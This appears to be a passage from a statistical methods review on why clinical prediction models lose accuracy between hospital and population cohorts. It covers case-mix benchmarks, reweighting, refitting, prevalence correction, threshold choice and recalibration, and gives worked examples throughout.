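Each term is the probability that person i is a case and person j is not, and pairs with tied risks count half. Take three people with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The probabilities for pairs in which the case has the higher risk add up to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.23. Those for pairs in which the case has the lower risk add up to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.23. The benchmark is the first sum divided by the total of both, 1.23 / 1.46, or 0.84.

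The change in the benchmark from the development cohort to the new one is the effect of case mix. The gap between the benchmark and the model's actual performance in the new cohort is the effect of incorrect coefficients. Van Klaveren's paper gives two examples, a model that predicts a poor outcome six months after a brain injury and one that predicts death within four years of bypass surgery or stenting.

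| | Brain injury | Bypass or stenting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the linear predictor, development / new | 1.03 / 1.11 | 0.90 / 0.97 |
| Benchmark, development / new | 0.749 / 0.767 | 0.707 / 0.719 |
| Calibration slope in the new cohort | 1.02 | 0.785 |
| Benchmark after correcting for the slope | 0.774 | 0.684 |
| Change due to case mix | +0.018 | +0.012 |
| Change due to coefficients | +0.007 | −0.035 |

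The last row compares the benchmarks before and after correction for the slope. For brain injury, the actual AUC was 0.779, close to the corrected benchmark. The ordinary concordance measure was less reliable for the heart patients because about 90% of them had no recorded death during follow-up, which tends to inflate the measure. Their more varied case mix offset about a third of the loss in concordance from weaker predictor effects.

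Case mix can hide such a loss completely. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a new population in which the predictor varied 1.5 times as much as in the development population but had only two-thirds of its original effect. The two changes cancelled out, so the AUC was 0.92 in both populations. The benchmark was 0.96, and the gap between it and the measured AUC showed that the coefficient was wrong for the new population.

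The benchmark assumes that people with the same predictor values have the same risk in both cohorts. A prevalence shift, which is common in diagnosis, breaks this assumption. The running example from the prevalence calculations has an AUC of 0.95 at every prevalence. But if a researcher applies uncorrected probabilities from a hospital with 30% prevalence to a population with 1% prevalence, the benchmark is about 0.91. The result would then look like a loss of 0.04 from case mix and a gain of 0.04 from better coefficients, although neither happened. If the researcher first corrects the intercept for the local prevalence, the benchmark returns to 0.95.

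A wrong intercept matters less for weaker models. In van Klaveren's simulations, lowering the true intercept from −1 to −3 raised the AUC only from 0.755 to 0.769, while the benchmark stayed at 0.761.

### Reweighting one cohort to resemble the other

Another method gives more weight to the people in one cohort who resemble those in the other. It needs individual records from both cohorts but does not require the prediction model to be correct. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, describe it for a cohort with known outcomes (the source) and a population where only the predictors are known (the target). Their paper measures squared error, and Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, extend the approach to the AUC. The steps are:

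1. Combine the two groups and fit a membership model on the predictors, this time leaving out the outcome.
2. Give each person in the source the weight P(target | X) / P(source | X), where X is that person's data.
3. Calculate the AUC in the source, counting each pair of a case and a non-case in proportion to the product of their two weights.

The result estimates the model's AUC in the target. If outcomes in the target are also known, comparing this estimate with the AUC measured there shows how much of the difference remains after adjusting for recorded case mix.

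The weights matter most for characteristics associated with larger or smaller errors. Steingrimsson and colleagues call these characteristics "prediction error modifiers". If a model predicts badly for people over 80, for example, its average error will be larger in any cohort with more of them.

The method assumes that people with the same recorded data have the same chance of the outcome in the source and the target, and that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source. The second assumption, known as overlap or positivity, often fails when the source is a hospital and the target is the general population. In this invented example, a researcher reweights 1,000 hospital patients to match the ages of 1,000 people from the population.

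| Age | Hospital patients | Population | Weight per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| 50 to 69 | 290 | 500 | 1.7 |
| 70 and over | 700 | 200 | 0.29 |

Ten patients now supply 30% of the total weight, so one wrong diagnosis among them could noticeably change the result. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of this loss of precision. Here it is about 101, meaning the 1,000 patients give about as much information as that many unweighted ones.

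Capping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 333. But people under 50 would then make up 12.5% of the weighted cohort instead of 30%, so the estimate would describe a different population. If the hospital had no patients under 50, no weights could correct for their absence, and the researcher would have to limit the comparison to people aged 50 and over.

According to *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022), weighting remains imprecise even when the membership model is correct. It can also be biased when that model is poor. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) derives an alternative that uses the source data to predict outcomes and averages over the people in the target. This avoids extreme weights but requires a good outcome model.

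de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, applied weighting to eight models for deep vein thrombosis in 12 external datasets. The AUCs varied less between datasets after weighting, so case mix accounted for part of the original variation. In their simulations, the estimates were unbiased only when the cohorts overlapped and the membership model allowed for curved relations. A plain logistic regression on age, for instance, can't describe a volunteer cohort that has few young people and few old ones.

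The researcher also has to choose which cohort to reweight. *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) recommends naming the target population in advance and estimating the AUC for that population. This seems sensible because reweighting a hospital cohort to resemble the public and reweighting a public cohort to resemble hospital patients can give different AUCs, and usually only one of them matters to the person deciding whether to use the model.

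### Refitting the model in the new cohort

If the new cohort has enough cases, a researcher can re-estimate the model's coefficients there, keeping the same predictors. The refitted model's AUC shows how well those predictors can rank people by risk in that cohort. If the original model's AUC is nearly as high, new coefficients would not improve the ranking much.

Nieboer and colleagues compared refitting with the benchmark for a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, pupil reactions and a test of movement. The model had an AUC of 0.71 in its development data. They tested it in 14 other studies, five of which are shown here.

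| Study | Spread relative to development | Benchmark AUC | Actual AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| HIT I | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| PHARMOS | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| APOE | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the AUC fell mostly because the patients were more uniform. In HIT I, the model did worse than its nearly unchanged AUC suggests, because the patients were much more varied and a correct model should have reached 0.77. Refitting raised the AUC to 0.79, so the three predictors were informative but the model had combined them badly for these patients. In PHARMOS, even the best coefficients gave an AUC of only 0.66, so the predictors were less informative there.

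The APOE study shows why both comparisons are useful. The model ranked patients there as well as a refitted model could, but far better than expected from its own predicted risks. The predictors must have had stronger effects in APOE than in the development data, but in roughly the same proportions to one another. Multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number doesn't change how patients are ranked, so comparing the model's ranking with a refitted model's can't detect this kind of error.

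Nieboer and colleagues also tested a proposed shortcut, a single significance test for whether a model transports. The test was wrong for both SLIN and HIT I, rejecting the model where mainly the case mix had changed and accepting it where the coefficients were wrong.

Refitting is unreliable in small cohorts. New coefficients can fit chance patterns in the data, which inflates the refitted AUC and makes the original model look worse by comparison than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the refitted model on resampled data. If a cohort has only 50 cases, too few to usefully retrain a large neural network, they can refit the network's last layer or fit a small regression to its outputs.

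### A fall in AUC, divided in two

Suppose a model for a rare outcome has an AUC of 0.86 in the hospital where it was developed and 0.69 in a population cohort. The standard deviation of its linear predictor is 1.5 in the hospital and 1.0 in the population cohort. Its calibration slope in the population cohort is 0.7.

| | Spread used in the formula | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1.5 | 0.86 | |
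| Population cohort, if the coefficients were right | 1.0 | 0.76 | −0.10 from case mix |
| Population cohort, actual | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7 | 0.69 | −0.07 from coefficients |

About three-fifths of the fall in measured accuracy comes from a more uniform group of people. The rest comes from predictors whose effects are 70% as strong as in the model.

This division depends on the order of the steps. If the effects weakened first, while the patients stayed as varied as in the hospital, the spread would be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 and the AUC would be 0.77. The weaker effects would then account for 0.09 of the fall in AUC and case mix for 0.08. Either order is valid, but the usual one starts with case mix, and a paper should state which it used.

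Chance also limits how precisely the fall can be divided between case mix and wrong coefficients. With 100 cases in a population cohort of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.63 to 0.75. The benchmark of 0.76 is just outside that interval, so the evidence that the coefficients are wrong would be fairly strong, but they could account for anywhere from a very small part of the fall to more than half of it.

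### Machine-learned models

For a neural network, the log-odds of the predicted probability can serve as the linear predictor, provided the probabilities are well calibrated in the development setting. Suppose a network is overconfident, and its log-odds have a spread of 2.0 when the correct spread is 1.0. The benchmark for a rare outcome is then 0.92 instead of 0.76. A researcher who didn't check calibration would wrongly conclude that the new setting had reduced the network's performance by 0.16.

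*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) found that developers had seldom used weighting to adapt clinical prediction models to a target population. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model, which learns what typical patients look like, to sort people at a new hospital into those who resemble the development patients and those who don't, and then measures the prediction model's performance in each group. In one test, with four hospitals for development and a fifth for validation, the prediction model performed worse at the fifth hospital than it had internally, even after matching. The paper attributes the remaining gap to a difference in how the predictors relate to the outcome, which weighting can't correct.

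*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) trains a model on one American hospital's intensive care patients and tests it at hospitals whose patients are younger, older or of a different ethnic mix. As a control, it also tests the model at a hospital with roughly average demographics. A large fall in performance there would probably have a cause other than age or ethnicity.

Data errors can look like changes in case mix. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method that searches for subgroups in which a model has become less accurate and tests whether the cause is a change in the predictors or in their relation to the outcome. For a model of hospital readmission, SHIFT found a 15.4% drop in accuracy in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the patients in the new data, and linked the drop to the number of emergency department visits. The researchers then found that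 they had extracted that number incorrectly from the records. After they corrected the error, case mix no longer explained a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

### Severity that nobody recorded

These methods use only recorded data, so none can detect a difference in unrecorded severity. Suppose the only predictor in a model for a rare disease is whether a person reports being breathless, and 30% of people do in both the hospital and the population cohort. Reporting breathlessness multiplies the odds of disease by 6 in the hospital, where it mostly means breathless at rest, but only by 2 in the population cohort, where it mostly means breathless on the stairs.

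The linear predictor has the same mean and spread in both cohorts. A membership model based on breathlessness can't distinguish the cohorts, so every person gets the same weight. The benchmark AUC is 0.71 in both cohorts, but the actual AUC in the population cohort is 0.58. Every method would attribute the whole loss to the coefficient, although the model was correct for the hospital patients and the cohorts actually differ in how breathless people are.

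The "coefficient part" of a fall in AUC is therefore everything that recorded case mix doesn't explain. Bertsimas and colleagues list differences in the intensity of follow-up as one possible cause, and errors in diagnosis also contribute to it. If researchers recorded how breathless each person is, they could attribute some of the loss to case mix instead. Severity of the disease itself is harder to include, because only people with the disease have a value for it, but researchers who have graded the cases can compare sensitivity within each grade.

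Without outcomes from the new cohort, researchers cannot test the assumption that people with the same data have the same risk in both cohorts. Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues make this point in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* and suggest examining how the results change if the assumption is false. In the breathlessness example, a researcher who thought the odds ratio outside the hospital could be anywhere from 2 to 6 would report an expected AUC between 0.58 and 0.71, instead of the single value of 0.71 that weighting gives.

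## Adjusting predicted risks and thresholds to a new setting

A model can rank people well in a new setting and still give nearly all of them the wrong risk. For a diagnostic model, a change in prevalence is expected to cause this error, and a single multiplication can correct it. If the cases or non-cases have also changed, the same multiplication can leave the risks badly wrong, so the right correction depends on how the settings differ.

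### Correcting for a known prevalence

For a person with data x, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of disease = [P(x | case) / P(x | non-case)] × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

In a pure prevalence shift, the ratio in square brackets is the same in both settings. Dividing the equation for the new setting by the equation for the old one removes it:

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

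Suppose a model trained at 30% prevalence predicts a 40% risk for someone in a new setting where prevalence is 3%. The predicted odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. The prevalence odds are 0.429 in the training setting and 0.031 in the new one, so we multiply the predicted odds by 0.031 / 0.429 = 0.072. The new odds are 0.048, a risk of about 4.6%. The same multiplier lowers a risk of 80% to 22% and a risk of 10% to 0.8%.

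On the log-odds scale, multiplying the odds by 0.072 adds −2.63 to the linear predictor. Everyone's score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC do not change.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) derives this correction for models trained on case-control data. The "old prevalence" in the formula is the share of cases in the training data, which may differ from the hospital's prevalence. If the developers sampled patients so that cases made up half the training set, the old prevalence is 50%.

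Temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate neural networks, can't adjust predictions for a change in prevalence. It divides every log-odds by the same constant. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever the constant, but a move from 30% to 3% prevalence should reduce it to 6.7%. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (2026) reports that 26.1% of the development patients had malignant nodules, compared with 47.8% of the test patients. Correcting for the new prevalence reduced the calibration error in the test data.

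### How much of the model to re-estimate

A researcher who has outcome data from the new setting can re-estimate part or all of the model. In this table, L is the original model's linear predictor.

| Method | New linear predictor | Local data needed | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | L + log of the multiplier | Prevalence only | Cases or non-cases differ in kind between settings |
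| New intercept | a + L | Predictions and outcomes, with enough cases to estimate the average risk | Predictors have stronger or weaker effects locally |
| New intercept and slope | a + bL | More cases, across the range of predicted risk | Some predictors' effects have changed more than others |
| Refitting | A new coefficient for every predictor | Predictor values, outcomes and many cases per coefficient | Cases are too few, or the local outcomes are unreliable |

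Swaminathan and colleagues cite a 2004 comparison of these methods that favoured small updates, such as a new intercept, over re-estimating every coefficient. Small updates require fewer cases, but even estimating a new intercept takes a fair number. For a rare disease, the intercept's standard error is at best about 1 divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 100 cases, the corrected odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, and with 10 cases by a factor of 1.9. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 100 cases requires giving the confirming test to about 10,000 people.

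Prior correction and a new intercept both add a constant to the linear predictor, but the two constants can be very different. The earlier model had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86 among hospital patients, but 0.67 and 0.96 in the population, where cases were milder and non-cases healthier. Suppose that prevalence is 30% in the hospital and 3% in the population, and that the model gives one risk to everyone it flags and another to everyone else.

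| Risk in the population | Flagged | Not flagged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital predictions, unchanged | 73% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| After prior correction | 16% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| After re-estimating the intercept | 33% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| True risk | 34% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Prior correction uses the right prevalence here but predicts fewer than half the cases, because it assumes false alarms are as common among non-cases as in the hospital. A new intercept works almost perfectly because the odds ratio between flagged and unflagged people happens to be similar in the two settings (45 and 47).

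Refitting the intercept is not always enough to recalibrate a model. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones with a refitted intercept. Applying a slope below 1 as well would reduce that error. The suggested cause was that the models were developed in a younger cohort and that the effects of body mass index and cholesterol change with age. If so, a single slope would only partly correct the predictions.

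Recalibrating a model with a new intercept or a positive slope does not change the order in which it ranks people. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (2026) tested a model for diabetic eye disease on a second public collection of retinal photographs. The model detected 92.7% of the cases serious enough for referral in the original collection but only 35.0% in the new one, and its AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795. Agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.873 to 0.455, and recalibration with local labels raised it only to 0.583.

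Refitting can improve the ranking, but it is risky once doctors are using the model. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A likely reason is that doctors treat the patients the model flags, some of those patients survive as a result, and the retrained model then assigns a low risk to similar patients.

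### Estimating the new prevalence without outcomes

A clinic may have a model's predictions for thousands of people but no confirmed diagnoses. If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, the clinic can estimate the new prevalence from the predictions alone.

The simpler method uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model flags cases and non-cases. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduce it with a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. One January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. That 5% is not the prevalence, because some of those patients are false positives and the model has missed other cases. With two outcomes,

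share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the hospital model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 1,225 of 10,000 people in a new setting. The estimated prevalence is (0.1225 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 3%.

Lipton and colleagues assume that the change is a pure prevalence shift, that the training data include both cases and non-cases, and that the model flags the two groups at different rates. They don't require the predicted probabilities to be calibrated.

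The estimate is noisy when the model is weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. In this example, chance variation in the number of people flagged gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 3.9%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the interval would run from below zero to about 8%. Uncertainty about the hospital's specificity matters even more when the disease is rare. If the specificity of 0.90 came from 700 non-cases, its confidence interval would be about 0.88 to 0.92, and prevalence could be from 0.1% to 5.8%.

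Saerens and colleagues proposed a method based on expectation-maximisation, which uses the predicted probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the prevalence in the training data.
2. Correct every prediction to the current estimate of prevalence, using the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected predictions as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

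Suppose the hospital model gives a risk of 78% to people it flags and 7% to everyone else. If it flags 12.25% of people in the new setting, the estimated prevalence falls from 30% to 15.5%, then to 10.1% and 7.6% in the next two rounds, and eventually settles at 3.0%. The estimate can settle much faster when a model gives a full range of probabilities, and Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their main simulation. The method needs reasonably well-calibrated predictions.

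They also tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, then applied them to test sets with 20% prevalence.

| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence estimated by expectation-maximisation | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Prevalence estimated from the confusion matrix | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy without adjustment | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
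| Accuracy after expectation-maximisation | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy after using the confusion matrix | 74.4% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy using the true prevalence | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

At least part of the seemingly large improvement for diabetes and liver disorders came from flagging fewer people. A rule that flagged no one would have been 80% accurate in all three test sets.

Adjusting for a change in prevalence that hasn't happened can slightly reduce accuracy. In a simulation by Saerens and colleagues, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.9% with expectation-maximisation and to 86.8% with the confusion matrix. They therefore recommend using a likelihood-ratio test to check for a change in prevalence before adjusting.

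### When severity or the scanner has changed too

Both methods fail if the kinds of cases or non-cases differ between settings. The model in the table of corrected risks flags 6.0% of people in the population, where the true prevalence is 3%. In the hospital, it flagged 14% of non-cases, so the confusion-matrix formula estimates the population prevalence at −11%. Expectation-maximisation can't produce a negative estimate and would move towards zero instead.

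Users can at least see that an impossible estimate is wrong. If the cases were milder but the non-cases were the same as in the hospital, the formula would give 2.1% instead of 3%, which looks plausible. The likelihood-ratio test does not protect against this error either, because it also assumes that only prevalence can have changed.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a partial remedy that divides cases and non-cases into unlabelled subgroups and estimates how common each subgroup is in the new data. This could correct for a change in the proportion of mild cases if the training data include some mild cases and they look the same in both settings. The method was tested on synthetic and remote-sensing data, not patient data.

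A new scanner can change a model's scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) describes a method that aligns the scores from a new site with those from a reference site, assuming that prevalence is roughly the same at both. If the disease were rarer at the new site, the alignment would hide the difference. Expectation-maximisation makes the opposite mistake by treating a scanner's effect as a change in prevalence. The paper advises against automatic recalibration when the cause of a shift is unclear.

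*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for identifying whether prevalence, the images' characteristics or both have changed. It examines the images as well as the model's outputs, because outputs alone can miss a change in how a site acquires images. The framework distinguished the three cases in tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. A finding that both had changed would rule out a simple correction for prevalence, but would not show which correction to use instead.

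### Experiments on medical images

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks for 30 public medical imaging tasks, then removed test images to make the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without adjustment for the new prevalence, the networks' calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling did not prevent this, but adding a constant to the scores and weighting the classes by their new prevalence kept the error close to zero.

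Thresholds tuned on the development data were also no longer the best after the shift. Recalibrating the predictions and then choosing the most probable class reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. Without recalibration, accuracy after the shift differed from its value on the development data by up to 0.18, and F1 by up to 0.46. Of 53 published studies that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

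Their workflow has five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the new setting, and check that the disease causes the features in the image.
2. Recalibrate on the development data, giving each class a weight of new prevalence / old prevalence.
3. Evaluate the model by its expected cost at the new prevalence.
4. Choose the decision rule that minimises this cost.
5. Validate the result on data from the new setting.

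For two classes, the expected cost in step 3 is

expected cost = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed case + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed case carries a loss of 9 and a false alarm a loss of 1, net benefit equals the prevalence minus one ninth of the expected loss. Prevalence is fixed within a given setting, so maximizing net benefit and minimizing expected loss lead to the same choice of model and threshold.

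The extended version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds that the new prevalence can be estimated accurately from the data. The 2023 experiments are good evidence about pure prevalence shifts, because Godau and colleagues created the shifts by removing images. They can't show how well the first four steps would work when a hospital and a population also differ in case mix, so the fifth step is essential.

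In a harder test, reported in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained nine types of network on a public collection of children's chest X-rays for pneumonia. They then calibrated the networks by temperature scaling on held-back training images. On the official test images, this reduced the average calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error rose in 9 of 26 runs.

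The thresholds did not transfer well either. Vangala and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity on the held-back images, which gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.787 on the test images. The best possible threshold would have given 0.870. Choosing the threshold so that the share of images flagged matched an assumed prevalence raised balanced accuracy to 0.863, closing 92% of the gap.

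The threshold was in the wrong place because the normal X-rays had changed. A change in prevalence alone would not have moved it, since the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity is the same at every prevalence. A classifier could tell normal training images from normal test images with an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.664 for images of pneumonia, and the networks wrongly flagged a third to a half of the normal test images. Matching the flagged share to the prevalence removed many of these false alarms, but the rule would work poorly for screening. In the running example at 1% prevalence, flagging only 1% of people would find 42% of cases.

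In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks. Their chest X-ray and retinal tests combined changes in equipment, population and prevalence. Methods that improved calibration under such shifts often worsened it on data like the training data, so a developer may need different calibrations for hospital and population cohorts.

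Evidence on how many labels a local update needs comes partly from outside medicine. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) simulated prevalence shifts in five text-classification datasets to test Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to listed options without task-specific training. Expectation-maximisation reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where calibration was worst, and had no clear effect on the others. Recalibration with labelled data reduced the error much further. A conventional classifier needed 100 to 250 labelled examples to overtake Jev at detecting hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests, but never clearly overtook it on another set. The number of labels needed is likely to vary between medical tasks too.

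### Which thresholds should move

The threshold probability used in net benefit depends on the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms, not on prevalence. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should stay at 10% in a new setting, as long as the predicted probabilities are correct there and the relative harms are the same. The model's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold will still change. The table shows this threshold applied to the running example, with an AUC of 0.95 in both settings.

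| Flagging at a correct risk of 10% | Hospital, 30% prevalence | Population, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| PPV | 59% | 28% |
| Net benefit | 0.266 | 0.004 |

The hospital's original cut-off had a net benefit of −0.0025 at 1% prevalence, but correcting the probabilities and using a 10% threshold makes the model slightly useful. A clinic that can't change the program's probabilities can get the same result by flagging only people whose uncorrected risk is above 82.5%.

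The model now misses 45% of cases in the population. A screening programme might find this unacceptable and require a sensitivity of 0.85. It would then have to flag everyone with a risk above 1.3%, which makes sense only if a missed case is about 75 times as bad as a false alarm.

Researchers have to recheck a threshold chosen for its sensitivity, even when the predicted probabilities are right on average, because milder cases can lower the sensitivity at a fixed score. This requires confirmed local cases, and even with 50, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 0.85 would extend about 0.10 on either side.

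When prevalence and costs are both uncertain, Flores and colleagues propose comparing models by their average cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of each.

A threshold can also fail when prevalence has hardly changed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography program at 12 British screening sites without affecting patients' care. They had set its threshold on data from 2016. In 2023 it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

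The program's AUC was 0.98 in both periods, and screening found cancer in about 0.8% of women in both the earlier study and the new one. Prior correction would therefore have made almost no difference. Newer scanners may be part of the explanation, because in the older data the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

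### Whether to recalibrate automatically

The usual advice is to update a model when its predictions don't match local outcomes. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), for example, describes recalibration and revision as well-established ways to keep models accurate as populations and medical practice change. Swaminathan and colleagues object to "reflexive recalibration", their term for updating a model without first asking why its predictions are wrong.

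A model developed at hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery might be miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If B's grading method is unusual, a model recalibrated for B will be worse than the original in most other hospitals. If B is about to adopt A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be worse than the original even at B.

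In one of their real examples, a model developed on men diagnosed in ordinary care underestimated how many prostate cancers found by screening were indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Men diagnosed in ordinary care usually see a doctor for a reason, so their cancers tend to be more aggressive. A new intercept might correct the average prediction, but knowing the cause lets doctors anticipate the same error in other screening programmes before collecting any data.

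*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) puts much more weight on local data. Youssef and colleagues argue that success in a few external datasets does not guarantee that a model will work at the next hospital, particularly if the model's inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care. They recommend testing a model at every site before use and at intervals afterwards. The first test could use old records or a silent period, in which the model makes predictions that don't affect care. The hospital could then use the results to fine-tune the model.

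Swaminathan and colleagues consider validation at every site impractical. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and each would need its own study of a sepsis model. Small numbers of cases also make automatic updates unreliable. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 15 cases at a clinic, chance alone could easily produce 8 or 23, and recalibrating to either count would make the predictions worse.

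The two positions are closer than they sound, and Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both papers. Repeated local validation tests whether the predictions are wrong, while Swaminathan objects to changing them before anyone knows why. A sensible policy would be to monitor every site that has enough cases, pool the data from similar small sites, and investigate a discrepancy before correcting it. Immediate correction is easier to justify when the cause is clear, as when a developer trained the model on equal numbers of cases and non-cases. A site may also need to change the threshold temporarily to protect patients during the investigation.

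Validation becomes harder to interpret once a model affects treatment. If doctors successfully treat the people it flags, fewer of them will have the predicted event, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. Recalibrating it would lower the predictions for the patients who benefit from treatment. Even models that stay calibrated after deployment may be useless for making decisions (*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, 2025).

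## Interpreting published comparisons of hospital and population cohorts

Readers of a published validation rarely have the patients' records, so they can't reweight a cohort or refit the model. But they can check whether the reported numbers fit the paper's explanation. The prevalence, threshold and observed-to-expected ratio are often enough to rule out an explanation, but they seldom show which explanation is right.

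### A lung-disease model that underestimated risk in a hospital

Du and colleagues, who reported the "negative external validation" mentioned earlier, built a logistic regression to identify chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women from nine predictors, including smoking, arthritis and self-rated health. They developed it on a US population survey, then tested it on an English survey and on patients at one hospital in Gansu, in north-western China. The model flags anyone with a predicted risk above 9.81%, the prevalence in the development group.

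| | US survey (development) | English survey | Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,578 | 4,574 | 650 |
| Prevalence | 9.8% | 6.8% | 17.1% |
| AUC | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.693 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | – | 0.72 | 2.76 |
| Mean predicted risk | 9.8% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Specificity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| PPV | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
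| Net benefit of the model | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Net benefit of referring everyone | 0 | −0.033 | 0.081 |

In the hospital, using the model was worse than having no model and referring everyone. The difference was equivalent to finding 28 fewer cases per 1,000 women with no reduction in false alarms. Someone who looked only at accuracy and PPV would conclude that the model worked best in the hospital.

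Du and colleagues blame spectrum bias, because hospital patients are sicker than people in a survey. If these women had been sicker in ways the model records, their predicted risks would have been higher, but their mean predicted risk (prevalence divided by the observed-to-expected ratio) was 6.2%, the lowest of any cohort. Of the hospital patients, 85% had never smoked, compared with 52% of the US women, and 31% had arthritis, compared with 62%. These differences lowered the predictions more than the patients' poorer self-rated health raised them. Lung disease was nearly twice as common in the hospital as in the US survey, even though the recorded predictors indicated it would be less common.

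A pure prevalence shift doesn't explain the results either. It would have left sensitivity and specificity unchanged and slightly raised the mean predicted risk, since cases tend to get higher scores. Correcting the predictions for the hospital's prevalence would raise their average only to about 11%, which is still more than a third too low. The direction of the errors is also unusual for a spectrum effect, which typically raises sensitivity and lowers specificity in hospital patients. Here, sensitivity fell and specificity rose.

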